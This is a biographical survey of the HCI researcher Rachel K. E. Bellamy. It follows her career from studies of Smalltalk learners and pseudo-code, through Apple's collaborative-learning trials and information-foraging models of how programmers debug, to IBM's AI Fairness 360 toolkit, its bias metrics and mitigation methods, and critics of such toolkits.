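# Rachel K. E. Bellamy: a career in human-computer interaction and human-centered AI

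## Psychology, programming and learning, 1985 to 2000

Rachel K. E. Bellamy is a psychologist who studies how people use computers. She has spent most of her career at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. Her best-known work is AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in data and machine-learning models, which she and a large team released in 2018. Her earlier research dealt mostly with programmers and learners, and her later research with how people judge and trust AI. An online bibliography lists at least 93 of her papers from 1990 to 2025, nearly all co-written.

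Bellamy came from psychology to human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. In a typical HCI project, researchers watch where people go wrong when trying to do something on a computer, work out what they misunderstood, build something better and watch again. Anthropologists, psychologists and visual designers help design systems alongside engineers and computer scientists, as Bayle, Bellamy and colleagues wrote in *Putting It All Together*, their report on a 1997 workshop.

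### Education and first research

Bellamy earned a Bachelor of Science in psychology with mathematics and computer science from the University of London, and a doctorate from the University of Cambridge in 1991. Her researchr profile and the biography for her keynote *Trusted AI* (2021) date the first degree to 1986 and place the doctorate in cognitive psychology, while other biographies give 1985 and cognitive science. Before she received the doctorate, she was publishing with John M. Carroll, then a researcher at IBM. Two of their papers appeared in April 1990 at CHI, the main annual conference in human-computer interaction. She did her postdoctoral work at Columbia University and IBM.

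Those papers belong to the psychology of programming, which asks what people have to know, remember and work out in order to write a program or understand someone else's. Two languages can express the same computations but differ greatly in how often people make mistakes in them. Researchers wanted to know why, what experts knew that beginners did not, and how much of the difficulty lay in the language rather than in the editors and other tools around it. Bellamy was interested in using the answers to design things. Her other papers from 1990 include "A psychology of programming for design" and "Redesigning Object-Oriented Programming Languages". She presented the second at a workshop of the Psychology of Programming Interest Group, and in 2010 she and Lawrance co-edited the group's *Proceedings of the 22nd Annual Workshop*.

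### Learning Smalltalk

The language in both CHI papers was Smalltalk, one of the first object-oriented languages. An object-oriented program consists of objects, each of which holds some data and the procedures that act on it, and the objects work by sending one another messages. A class is the template for objects of one kind. Programmers like this arrangement because they can reuse existing classes, but it is hard for beginners. Smalltalk comes with a large library of ready-made classes, and the code behind a single mouse click may be spread across many of them, so a beginner can't read it from top to bottom in one place.

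*A View Matcher for learning Smalltalk* (Carroll, Singer and colleagues, including Bellamy, 1990) described a tool for this problem. A standard Smalltalk browser displays static code, one class at a time. The View Matcher showed the learner several linked views of a running application at once. The views changed as the program ran, so the learner could match events on the screen with the parts of the program responsible for them.

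The designers explained the View Matcher through two scenarios in which a user explores the model-view-controller paradigm. This is Smalltalk's convention for building interactive programs, in which one object (the model) holds the data, another (the view) draws it, and a third (the controller) handles the mouse and keyboard. It makes a good example because the division is invisible to the program's users and hard to see in a code listing, where the three parts sit in separate classes. The scenarios illustrate the design but do not measure whether learners understood Smalltalk sooner with the View Matcher than without it.

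The second paper, *Smalltalk scaffolding* (Rosson, Carroll and Bellamy, 1990), covered the lessons, a curriculum built on Carroll's "minimalist" model of instruction. In the minimalist view, adults learning software have something they want to get done, so they skip the manual, try things, guess from what they already know and get into trouble. A long explanation at the start only delays them. The team therefore kept instruction short and let learners begin quickly, on examples that resembled real work. The lessons left room for reasoning and improvising, tied the text to what was on the screen, drew on prior knowledge, and helped people notice and recover from their mistakes.

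Rosson and colleagues then watched people use the curriculum and changed it significantly. Their observations are useful evidence, but more about the design than the learning, because watching people can show that a lesson confuses them without establishing how much they learn from the revised one. In *A view matcher for reusing smalltalk classes*, Rosson, Carroll and Sweeney (1991) adapted the tool for programmers who wanted to fit an existing class into a new design and needed to see worked examples of that class in use.

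### Why experts write pseudo-code

Bellamy turned from studying beginners to studying experts in *What Does Pseudo-Code Do?* (Bellamy, 1994), an article she wrote alone for the journal *Human-Computer Interaction*. Pseudo-code is a rough version of a program that mixes ordinary language with programming notation, such as "for each customer, if the bill is overdue, send a reminder". Computers cannot run it, so the programmer has to rewrite it in a real programming language.

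Bellamy studied experienced programmers' use of pseudo-code. Unlike students who are shaky on the programming language, they know it well, so a poor grasp of syntax cannot be the main reason they write pseudo-code. Her psychological analysis examined what the notation does for the person using it. Although a computer cannot run pseudo-code, a few lines may help programmers keep a plan on paper while they attend to a detail, or decide the order of the steps before deciding exactly how to write them. Later, at IBM, Bellamy studied how experienced programmers search through code.

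### Conversation as a way of learning

When the pseudo-code article came out, she was already working in Apple's research laboratory, the Advanced Technology Group. According to an author's note in Bellamy and Woolsey's *Learning Conversations* (1998), she had spent five years there, so she arrived in about 1993. She was a project lead and, according to O'Reilly's conference biography *Rachel Bellamy* (2019), led an interdisciplinary team that worked with schools and with the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. She also worked with Apple Classrooms of Tomorrow, Apple's research programme on computers in everyday teaching.

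Her 2021 biography credits her with developing and field-testing "some of the earliest examples" of online, media-rich, collaborative learning environments. The claim to be early has to rest on "media-rich", because networked classrooms already existed. Bellamy and Woolsey cite one, the National Geographic Society's Kids Network, from 1988, as a way for students to communicate with distant peers.

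The Apple team added something to point at. When people talk face to face, they point to objects, sketch on whiteboards and hold things up, which makes clear what "it" and "that one" refer to. HCI researchers call such objects conversational props. People who converse only by typing don't have these props, and Bellamy and Woolsey cite an experiment which found that such people have difficulty establishing common ground.

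Media Fusion, which Borovoy, Cooper and Bellamy (1994) introduced in a two-page paper, *Media fusion*, was one attempt to restore the props. It linked text and video messages to views from a software application, so that students could show what they were arguing about. *Supporting collaborative learning through the use of electronic conversational props* (Bellamy, Cooper and Borovoy, 1994) is an ethnographic study of students in California and Washington, D.C., who used the system to discuss global warming. The researchers observed and described what the students did in their own setting. Such a study can show how students use a prop, but without a comparison group it cannot establish whether they learned more with one.

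Bellamy and Woolsey later set out the wider theory. They held that conversations from which people learn depend on six things:

- events that bring people together at a set time, with an opening, a middle and some kind of conclusion
- a learning attitude, in which people explain, justify and question without dismissing one another
- peers who share an interest and trust each other
- access to expertise
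- activities that provide a shared experience to talk about
- conversational props

They argued that if one element is missing, the rest work badly. Without an expert, for instance, a class may never come across the important concept. They called the model descriptive and based it on their projects with teachers and their reading of others' research. Nobody tested it by removing one element at a time.

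### The weather trial

The most fully documented field test was of the Multimedia Bulletin Board, prototype software that let users post video messages to shared boards, annotate each other's messages and start new boards. In 1993 the Apple team and the Exploratorium tried it with a class of fourth graders (aged nine and ten) who were studying weather.

The children went out in groups with a video camera and filmed puddles and clouds. They turned the footage into messages with questions, such as why clouds move and whether they disappear, and sent them to the museum. Museum staff replied with notes, videos of relevant exhibits or instructions for simple experiments. To explain why clouds are dark underneath, they showed a light shining on a stack of wax blocks. The top blocks were bright and the lower ones darker because the light scattered on its way down. The children repeated the experiments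 in class. Their teacher often projected the boards on a big screen and led a discussion, which produced new questions for the museum. The teacher also wrote to the museum separately to ask about the science and request further activities.

Bellamy and Woolsey quote part of one discussion among children. One child asked why light would not pass through a cloud if a cloud is just gas. A second child answered that the cloud was liquid, in tiny drops. A third said it was "like in the form of a gas", and the second agreed. The first asked again why the light could not get through, and the third replied that water can be a gas too.

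The authors present this as children questioning one another and finding the assumption behind a question, which is fair. But the class also talked itself out of the right answer. The second child had it: clouds are visible because droplets scatter light, whereas water vapour is transparent. So the extract is decent evidence that the children talked in the way the project hoped for, and poor evidence that they came to understand clouds. (It does rather support the authors' insistence on having an expert within reach.)

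Bellamy and Woolsey also report that the students became much better at asking questions and listening. They give no measurements for this, and the trial involved a single class. They worried about scale, since the museum's staff could answer one class, and ended by asking how thousands of students could have conversations like these.

### A newspaper for the laboratory

The next test used adults, beginning with the researchers' own colleagues in the Learning Communities Group, which Apple formed in September 1996. *In Search of Design Principles for Tools and Practices to Support Communication* (Houde, Bellamy and Leahy, 1998) describes their attempts to get the group's members to tell each other what they were working on. The researchers used the six-part model as their guide and assumed from the start that software alone would not be enough.

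The team first tried serving tea and cookies in the shared kitchen every day at 3:45, and people turned up and talked. Next the team tried a wall in the kitchen where people could pin paper markers about their projects, each with a barcode that opened a web page on a nearby computer. Within two weeks almost nobody was posting. The team interviewed every member of the lab. People said that markers took too much effort and that they felt self-conscious about how theirs looked, and someone suggested email.

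That led to an online newspaper. Anyone could email its address, and the software used the subject line as a headline and the body as the story. A projector displayed the front page on a wall in the lounge. The lab posted about two stories a day, more than the wall had previously attracted but fewer than the designers wanted. They added an inside page, an archive and a surrounding intranet, but people kept reading the front page in the lounge and ignored nearly everything else.

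The team then gave a version of the newspaper to teachers who trained other teachers for Apple. These trainers travelled constantly, met once a year and could see the newspaper only in a web browser. In the first three months, about 25 percent of them posted something, and all of them said they read it. Activity dropped over the next three months. The trainers had tried to hold discussions in the newspaper, which the software handled badly, and they had too many other tools to keep up with. Once new stories became scarce, trainers who checked and found nothing new concluded that no one else was reading and stopped reading too.

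Houde and colleagues concluded that a public display in a shared space matters a great deal, because reading it takes no effort. The comparison suggests this, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The trainers had trouble connecting through their internet providers and were spread over many time zones, while the lab members were trying out their own laboratory's product. Still, this is the best documented of the Apple trials, because Houde and colleagues reported its duration and rate of use and described the decline frankly.

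### From Apple to IBM

Bellamy most likely moved from Apple to IBM's Watson Research Center in 1998, judging by the affiliations on her papers. The report on the March 1997 workshop lists her under Apple Computer. The author's notes of April 1998 still describe her as working in Apple's Advanced Technology Group, although they give a professional society's email address for her and an Apple address for Woolsey. Two conference papers from January 1999 carry the Watson address: Bellamy, Boguraev and Kennedy's *Dynamic visual metaphors for news story abstractions* and Boguraev, Bellamy and Kennedy's *Dynamic presentation of phrasally-based document abstractions*. The catalogue records have only one institution for all three authors, but the address is probably Bellamy's because she is the first author of one of the papers.

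The project seems to have moved with her. The 1999 papers are about software that picks out the most telling phrases in a news story, displays them in sequence, and lets readers see more of the text. An earlier version ran at Apple, where it supplied outside news to the laboratory's newspaper.

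## From programmers' tools to AI assistants at IBM, 2001 to 2017

Early in her time at IBM, Bellamy worked on the interface of WatchPad, a computer in a wristwatch, and on Easi-Order, which let customers of the supermarket chain Safeway order groceries from a palm-sized computer. She co-wrote a 2001 article on Easi-Order's usability problems.

She then returned to studying programmers. Between 2007 and 2013 she published papers with Joseph Lawrance and Margaret Burnett of Oregon State University, and others, on how programmers find their way around code that someone else wrote. In one laboratory study the team often cited, programmers spent 35 percent of their time moving around the code.

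### Debugging as foraging

Psychologists had usually explained debugging as a process in which the programmer forms a hypothesis about what is wrong, then looks for evidence. Two of the best-known theories came from studies of short programs on paper, which people could read from beginning to end, something nobody can do with a program of 80,000 lines. Hypotheses are also of limited use to people who build programming tools, because a tool cannot observe what a programmer is thinking.

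The team tried information foraging theory instead. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed it at the PARC research laboratory in the 1990s, on the idea that people seek information as animals seek food, weighing its expected value against the effort of getting it. The theory had already done well at predicting which links people click on websites. Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues (2013), in *How Programmers Debug, Revisited*, applied its terms to debugging as follows:

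- The **predator** is the programmer.
- The **prey** is whatever the programmer needs to know to fix the bug.
- A **patch** is a place where the prey may be, such as a document, a class or a method (a named procedure within a class).
- A **cue** is a word or other sign that hints at what lies behind a link.
- **Information scent** is the programmer's own sense of how likely a cue is to lead to the prey.
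- The **topology** is the network of routes from patch to patch.

Scent exists only in the programmer's head, unlike cues, which are on the screen, so software has to approximate it. The team did this by comparing the words around a link with those in the bug report, and treated similar wording as a sign of strong scent. This method is crude because it misses different words with the same meaning, which a programmer can recognize, but a computer can apply it to every link in a large program.

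### How the model makes a prediction

Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues (2008) introduced the Programmer Flow by Information Scent (PFIS) model in *Using Information Scent to Model the Dynamic Foraging Behavior of Programmers*. They adapted it from an algorithm for websites. It needs a bug report, the source code and a starting place.

PFIS first lists the links, which are all the jumps a programmer can make with one click. In Eclipse, the programming environment in these studies, clicking on a method's name can open its definition. Almost every name in the code is a link like this, so code has far more links than a typical web page.

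PFIS then collects the words in and around each link. It splits up compound names, so that "getSafeXMLFeedURL" becomes "get safe xml feed url", and trims word endings so that "titles" matches "title". Each word gets a weight:

weight = *f* × log(*N* / *n*)

Here *f* is how often the word occurs in a piece of text, relative to the commonest word there, *N* is the number of texts and *n* is the number that contain the word. A rare word therefore counts for more than a common one, and a word that occurs in every text counts for nothing. The link's words and the bug report's words now form two lists of weights, *d* and *q*, which PFIS treats as vectors and compares by the cosine of the angle between them:

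similarity = (*d* · *q*) / (|*d*| × |*q*|)

The result is 0 if the two texts have no words in common and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions. PFIS divides each link's score by the total for all the links that leave the same place, and uses the result as the probability that a programmer there will follow that link.

The last step, spreading activation, simulates a crowd of programmers moving through the code:

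*A*(*t*) = α × *PS* × *A*(*t* − 1) + *E*

*A* is the amount of activation at each place after round *t*, *PS* contains the link probabilities, and *E* adds new activation at the starting place in every round. α controls how much activation moves on. The team set α to 1, so all the activation moved on, and ran 100 rounds.

In an invented example, a bug report for an online shop reads "Basket shows wrong total after discount", and the programmer starts in a method called showBasket. The word "basket" occurs throughout the program, so it carries little weight compared with the rarer words "total" and "discount".

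| Link | Similarity to the bug report | Probability of following it |
|---|---|---|
| showBasket to calculateTotal | 0.60 | 75% |
| showBasket to loadBasket | 0.20 | 25% |
| showBasket to setColour | 0 | 0% |
| calculateTotal to applyDiscount | 0.45 | 90% |
| calculateTotal to roundPrice | 0.05 | 10% |
| loadBasket to openFile | 0.10 | 100% |

In the first round, 75 percent of the activation leaving showBasket goes to calculateTotal. In the second, 90 percent of that goes on to applyDiscount, which therefore receives 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 units. After two rounds the places hold 3 units in total, so applyDiscount has 22.5 percent, just behind calculateTotal with 25 percent and well ahead of loadBasket with about 8 percent, even though showBasket has no direct link to applyDiscount. Comparing each link with the bug report would not, by itself, account for this two-step route.

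### Twelve IBM programmers and two problems

The team tested PFIS on recordings of 12 professional programmers at IBM, each with at least two years of Java experience. The programmers worked on RSSOwl, an open-source news reader with 193 class files, which they had not seen before. They had an hour for each of two real requests from the project's website, and they thought aloud as they worked. One request reported that some headlines showed raw HTML codes instead of the proper characters. The other asked for a feature that would delete old news items automatically.

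Lawrance, Bellamy and Burnett (2007), in *Scents in Programs*, had already found that word similarity was a significant predictor of where professional developers went. The 2008 paper compared PFIS with three alternatives, one using only words, one using only links, and one predicting each participant's visits from those of all the others. It measured accuracy by the rank correlation between the predictions and each programmer's actual visits to classes, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

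| Predictor | Broken feature | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.204 | 0.171 |
| Links only | 0.221 | 0.185 |
| PFIS (words and links) | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| All other programmers pooled | 0.328 | 0.212 |

These correlations are weak, but even the pooled visits of 11 colleagues gave a correlation of only 0.328, so the programmers must have differed a good deal among themselves. PFIS came fairly close to that figure on the broken feature, and it was significantly better than using one programmer's visits to predict another's. On the missing feature, it had no advantage over words or links alone.

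The difference was larger for moves from one class to another. PFIS marked 3 percent of all possible moves as likely. These included 42 of the 61 moves that participants made more than once while working on the broken feature, but only 33 of the 103 they repeated while working on the missing one.

Lawrance and colleagues looked for the reason in four of the recorded sessions. On the broken feature, one participant had a concrete idea of the fault in under two minutes and another in about five. On the missing feature, two participants took 23 and 29 minutes to reach a comparable point. The broken-feature report described specific symptoms, which gave participants and the model useful words to look for. A missing feature has no code to find, so the programmer must look for a suitable place to add it. Participants also often returned to classes they had just left, which PFIS did not account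 for.

These findings describe where programmers went, which may have been the wrong places. In *Can information foraging pick the fix?*, Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues (2008) therefore compared the text of more than 200 open-source bug reports and feature requests with the files that developers eventually changed. Word similarity narrowed down the right files quite well. This result is more encouraging for tool builders, because their aim is to lead programmers to the fix rather than to reproduce the routes programmers take.

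The 2013 article returned to the IBM recordings to examine what the participants had said, with usable data from 10 of the 12. They talked about following scent roughly four times as often as they stated hypotheses. The researchers acknowledged that this could exaggerate the difference, because saying "let me look in this folder" may be easier than putting a half-formed theory into words. They also counted as hypotheses only explicit statements about where the bug was or how to fix it.

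A more practical finding was that the bug report predicted people's next moves better than their own spoken remarks did. Remarks such as "Where is that?" are of little use to a program that compares words. PFIS again predicted better than plain word similarity on the broken feature and worse on the missing one. At one setting on the broken feature, its list of suggestions had a 90 percent chance of including the programmer's next location, but also included about 20 percent of all the wrong locations. This result supports the theory, but in a program with 1,000 locations the list would have about 200 suggestions, too many to be practical.

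The 2008 model comparison and the 2013 article are based on the same programmers doing the same two tasks, so they are not independent confirmations. Those programmers were also new to the code, and people who have maintained a program for years may search it differently.

### Allowing for goals that change

PFIS took the bug report as the programmer's goal from start to finish. In practice, a programmer looking for a display fault may discover that they need to know how the program reads its files, and start looking for that instead. In *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals*, Lawrance, Burnett and colleagues (2010) introduced PFIS2 to deal with such shifts. They tested versions of it on programmers' daily work over seven months and reported that it predicted the programmers' movements very well, even as goals and code changed.

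A revised version, PFIS3, shows how this can work without asking programmers what they want. It starts from the method the programmer is looking at rather than from the bug report, so its estimate of what is relevant changes as the programmer moves through the code. Activation passes from that method to the words in it, and then to other methods that contain the same words or have links to it. One variant gives extra activation to methods the programmer has visited recently, and the boost shrinks by a tenth for each step back in time.

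In *Modeling Programmer Navigation*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2011) compared PFIS3 with simpler predictors. They recorded one undergraduate fixing bugs in two open-source programs, a text editor and a diary manager. They counted 123 moves when they included only his clicks, and 676 when they included every method that came into view, mostly through scrolling.

The best simple rule for predicting where the student would go next depended on whether clicks or views were counted. For clicks, the best rule was that he would return to somewhere he had been recently, and its ten best guesses included the right method 54 percent of the time. For views, the best rule was that he would go to a nearby method in the same file, which succeeded 87 percent of the time. Predictions based on similarity to the bug report succeeded only 4 percent of the time for clicks and 7 percent for views. Piorkowski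 and colleagues found these low rates surprising after the earlier results and suggested that the wording of the reports might be responsible.

PFIS3 had its largest lead over the simple rules when limited to one guess. The version with recent visits correctly predicted 20.3 percent of clicks, and the basic version 21.6 percent of views, while no simple rule got above 4.1 percent on either. With ten guesses, PFIS3's lead over the best simple rule was slight for clicks and disappeared for views. The results came from one student and may reflect his habits as much as those of programmers in general, but they show that whether a model seems to perform well can depend on what researchers count as a move.

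The team also built software that recommended places to look in the code. In *Reactive Information Foraging*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2012) found that recommendations were significantly better when they used the structure of the code as well as its words. Participants used the recommendations to discover new places and as shortcuts to places they already knew. Recommendations were more useful when they were based on the assumption that programmers' goals change rapidly rather than persist, which supports the thinking behind PFIS2.

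A year later, *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2013) examined what nine professional developers looked for while debugging. The developers spent half their time foraging. They also did more "enrichment" than the researchers expected. Enrichment is the theory's term for rearranging one's surroundings to make the search easier, for instance by keeping useful files open in tabs.

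Other researchers have continued to extend the model. In *PFIS-V*, Srinivasa Ragavan, Pandya and colleagues (2017) adapted it for programmers who keep many similar versions of the same program, and improved its accuracy by up to 25 percent. AlphaGalileo's *New Model Uses Team Interactions to Predict Next Steps in Collaborative Work* (2026) describes a version for teams that also draws on what teammates do and say to one another. This version predicted 81.5 percent of moves in a study of ten three-person teams.

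### Predicting how long a task takes

Bellamy's work with Bonnie John, of Carnegie Mellon University and IBM, dealt with people who already know where to go, unlike the people that information foraging describes. John's software CogTool predicts how long a skilled user will take over a task. A designer sketches the screens and demonstrates the steps, and CogTool adds up the time needed for keystrokes, pointer movements and thinking. Designers can therefore compare two designs before anyone programs them. The predictions apply only to users who know the procedure and make no mistakes, so a design that does well in CogTool may still confuse a beginner.

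Bellamy, John and Kogan's 2011 paper "Deploying CogTool" applied the method in real-world software development, where a predicted time gives designers and programmers something specific to discuss. The bibliography *Rachel K. E. Bellamy* also lists papers on predictions for different age groups and for skilled users of screen readers, which read the contents of a screen aloud. In "Human performance regression testing" (2013), Swearngin, Cohen, John and Bellamy adapted regression testing to check whether a change to a program had made its users slower. A regression test normally checks that a change has not broken something that used to work.

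### The turn to AI

By the mid-2010s, Bellamy was working increasingly on decision-making and systems that support it. Zhang, Bellamy and Kellogg presented "Designing Information for Remediating Cognitive Biases in Decision-Making" at CHI in 2015. The paper treated cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as giving too much weight to the first figure one hears, as a problem to be addressed by designing the information given to decision-makers.

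In 2016 Bellamy co-authored "Trials and tribulations of developers of intelligent systems", a field study that extended her interest in programmers to the people who build AI. The fault in an ordinary program is usually in the code, but a system that learns from examples can go wrong because of the examples, in which case the code may contain no error. A companion paper that year dealt with visual displays to help people with little machine learning expertise diagnose their models.

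She also worked on a "cognitive" meeting room, "cognitive" being IBM's favoured term at the time for AI-based systems. The project produced a design paper in 2015 and a second paper, "Mr. Jones", in 2017. "Mr. Jones" described steps towards a room that would act without being asked as well as respond to requests. Such a room has to estimate what the people in it are trying to achieve, much as PFIS2 had to estimate what a programmer was looking for.

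*Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017) applied foraging theory to people trying to understand an AI that played the strategy game StarCraft. These people had to decide which parts of the game were worth their attention. At CHI that year, Bellamy took part in a panel called "Human-Agent Collaboration: Can an Agent be a Partner?"

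## The Human-AI Collaboration Group and AI Fairness 360, 2018 to 2021

By 2018 Bellamy was managing the Human-AI Collaboration Group at the Watson Research Center. The group was made up of human-computer interaction experts, user experience designers and user experience engineers, according to O'Reilly's programme for a London conference that October.

Much of Bellamy's work in these years was part of a set of projects that IBM called "trusted AI". In the slides for *Fair AI in Practice*, a November 2020 talk, she asked what it takes to trust a machine's decision besides 99 percent accuracy. Her questions were whether the decision was fair, whether people could understand it, whether anyone had tampered with the system and whether it was accountable. IBM had a project for each question, and Bellamy contributed to three of the four. Her group's contribution is hard to separate because the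 projects drew on several IBM teams. Kush Varshney, for example, worked on AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) but led a different group.

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) lists its 18 authors alphabetically, so the usual citation, "Bellamy et al.", does not show that Bellamy led the AIF360 project. IBM Research's launch post, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, also alphabetically lists 19 team members in New York and India, and describes the toolkit as a summer project. Samuel Hoffman made 160 of the 358 recorded changes to the code, far more than anyone else, according to Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*. Two other members had previously written papers with Bellamy: Stephanie Houde, on the newspaper at Apple, and Yunfeng Zhang, on cognitive biases.

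### Too many definitions of fairness

A model that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudices in them. It can also go wrong because some groups appear too rarely or too often in the data. Deleting race or gender from the records does not solve the problem, because other details are correlated with them. Bellamy's slides include the case of an experimental Amazon recruiting system that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

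By 2018 researchers had proposed many remedies and at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. The differences between definitions mattered outside universities too. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, falsely flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the analysis. Bellamy and colleagues considered this fundamentally a dispute over which fairness metric was right. They also cited a proof that no system can satisfy all the definitions at once.

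AIF360 put 71 metrics and nine bias mitigation algorithms into one free library for the programming language Python. Most earlier open-source tools only measured bias and did not reduce it. Other researchers had invented most of the methods in AIF360, but the IBM team made them work in the same way, so that a data scientist could try several on the same data without rewriting the program each time.

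### Measuring bias in a set of loans

Suppose that a bank gives loans to 40 of 100 applicants from an unprivileged group and 60 of 100 from a privileged group. In AIF360's terms, the privileged group is the one that has historically had a systematic advantage, and the loan is the favourable outcome. Two of the simplest metrics compare the groups' rates of favourable outcomes:

disparate impact = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

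statistical parity difference = 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20

Equal approval rates would give a disparate impact of 1 and a statistical parity difference of 0. A disparity can look small by one measure and large by the other. If the bank approved 1 percent of one group and 2 percent of the other, the statistical parity difference would be only −0.01, but the disparate impact would be 0.50, worse than in the first example.

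Neither metric takes account of who would have repaid. Equal opportunity difference does, by comparing the groups' true positive rates, which here means the share of creditworthy applicants who get loans. Average odds difference averages that gap with the gap in false positive rates, the share of uncreditworthy applicants who get loans. If the bank's 40 and 60 successful applicants are exactly the people who would repay, both of these metrics are 0, a perfect result, but disparate impact is still 0.67. Choosing between the metrics therefore requires a judgment about which comparison matters.

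### Reducing bias

The nine algorithms act at different stages, and the choice among them depends partly on what the user can change. For example, a company that has bought a finished model can usually adjust only its predictions.

| Stage | What changes | Algorithms in the first release |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training data | Reweighing, optimized pre-processing, learning fair representations, disparate impact remover |
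| During training | The learning method | Adversarial debiasing, prejudice remover |
| After training | The predictions | Equalized odds, calibrated equalized odds, reject option classification |

Adversarial debiasing trains a model alongside a second one that predicts each person's group from the first model's predictions. The first model is trained to be accurate while making the group harder to predict. When a model's prediction is uncertain, reject option classification gives the favourable outcome to members of the unprivileged group and the unfavourable outcome to members of the privileged group.

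Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, is the easiest to work through by hand. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more during training:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The top line is the share of records expected in a category if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom line is the actual share. In the loan example, each group makes up half of the 200 applicants and half of all applicants get loans, so the expected share in every category is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

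| Category | People | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged, loan | 40 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Unprivileged, no loan | 60 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Privileged, loan | 60 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Privileged, no loan | 40 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, both groups in the training data have a loan rate of 50 percent, so disparate impact is 1 and statistical parity difference is 0. A model trained on this data may still make unequal predictions, because it uses details such as income and employment. If unprivileged applicants have lower incomes on average, and income helps to predict the outcome even after weighting, the model will continue to refuse a larger share of them. New applicants may also differ from those in the training data.

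The paper includes an example from census records, in which the favourable outcome is an income above $50,000. On records held back from training, reweighing shrank the statistical parity difference between women and men from −0.2021 to −0.0119. This difference was measured on the recorded incomes, so it does not show how a model trained on the weighted records would treat women.

### What the tests found

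The team therefore tested trained models as well. It used three datasets common in fairness research: 45,222 census records, 6,167 COMPAS records and 1,000 German credit records. It randomly split each dataset into 50 percent for training, 20 percent for choosing the model's cutoff and 30 percent for testing, and repeated this 25 times.

On the census data, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing and optimized pre-processing made predictions considerably fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness a good deal, but it significantly reduced accuracy. The two equalized odds methods had little effect. Results on the COMPAS data were more mixed, although reweighing and reject option classification still did well.

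The repeated splits mattered because fairness scores varied much more than accuracy from one split to the next, and varied most on the small German dataset. A company that tests its model once, on a few hundred people, could easily get a reassuring fairness score by luck.

### A simpler demonstration

AIF360 also came with a website where people could try it without programming. This part of the project was closest to the expertise of Bellamy's group, and it went through several versions. In the early mock-ups, users began by choosing a dataset, one or two protected attributes, and one of up to five metrics. Even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming because they did not yet know how to make these choices.

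In the redesigned version, users only had to choose one of three datasets. The site then showed them results for two protected attributes on all five metrics, and they could pick an algorithm and compare the results before and after applying it. Based on what they learned from users, the designers also coloured the range of values that counted as fair and put the details in an overlay. The approach is much like that of the Smalltalk lessons Bellamy worked on in 1990, which let beginners start on a working example and left the explanations for later. The paper does not report how many people tried the mock-ups or measure what users learned from the final version.

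The redesign made the demonstration easier, but anyone who moved on to the toolkit itself still had to work out which metrics and algorithms suited their case. According to the project's own introduction to the code, this "may be confusing."

### Her public views

Bellamy spoke about fairness at several conferences in these years. In London in 2018, she and her IBM colleague Casey Dugan argued that data bias is a user interface problem as well as an AI problem. Many people who make decisions with a model's help are not AI experts and see only what an application shows them. Bellamy and Dugan discussed how to display predictions so that these people can tell whether the predictions are fair. Bellamy also studied this question in experiments.

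The following April she taught a half-day tutorial in New York for working data scientists and developers. Bellamy, Varshney and colleagues (2019) reported in *Introducing the AI Fairness 360 toolkit* that the toolkit by then had 73 metrics and 10 algorithms.

Bellamy acknowledged in her 2020 slides that even experts find it hard to know which metrics and algorithms to use, and when. She called input from stakeholders "crucial" because improving one thing can make another worse, and she wanted more discussion with specialists in law, public policy and the social sciences. The unsolved problems she listed included metrics for particular fields and the detection of "fairness drift", in which a model that was fair at first becomes less so.

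She also expected trust in AI to become a concern for software engineers, as testing and security already are. The comparison with testing works well for drift, because a team could rerun its fairness checks after every change, as it does with regression tests. It works less well for deciding what to check, because a programmer usually knows what result a test should produce, whereas people disagree about what a fair result would be. That disagreement is presumably why she wanted stakeholders involved.

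By the time of that talk, Bellamy chaired IBM's Exploratory Computer Science Council. According to her 2021 biography, the council oversaw exploratory research in areas such as biologically inspired computing and artificial general intelligence.

### Critics and users

Some critics object to the whole approach. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review that compares software engineering with the human sciences, found 20 articles complaining that AI practitioners reduce people's experience to categories they can count, then apply a fix without asking why the bias exists. If a bank refuses more applicants from a poor district, AIF360 can equalize the approval rates, but it cannot explain why the district is poor.

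Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) made a related criticism in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, a study of 27 AI ethics toolkits. They found that the toolkits often recommended involving the people a system affects but rarely explained how. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual specialists and offered little guidance for employees whose managers do not want to hear about ethical problems.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners work with AIF360 and Fairlearn, a similar toolkit that Microsoft started. They first gave the practitioners a dataset on Portuguese secondary school students and asked them to build a model for deciding who needed tutoring. The practitioners then explored both toolkits and tried to apply one of them.

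Most participants copied code straight from the examples, and only one tried to think through the implications of the choice of metric or sensitive attribute. Five of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, switched to sorting students into categories because the toolkits supported that better. Seven tried to make their models fair by removing or ignoring sensitive details such as sex, a mistake Bellamy warns against in her slides.

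These participants were new to both toolkits and had about half an hour to explore them, so some of the copying may be due to the study's setup. But Deng and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, and 14 of the 24 who answered the relevant question said they would look for the fastest available solution at work. Some participants liked AIF360 as a place to learn about fairness, which was one of its purposes.

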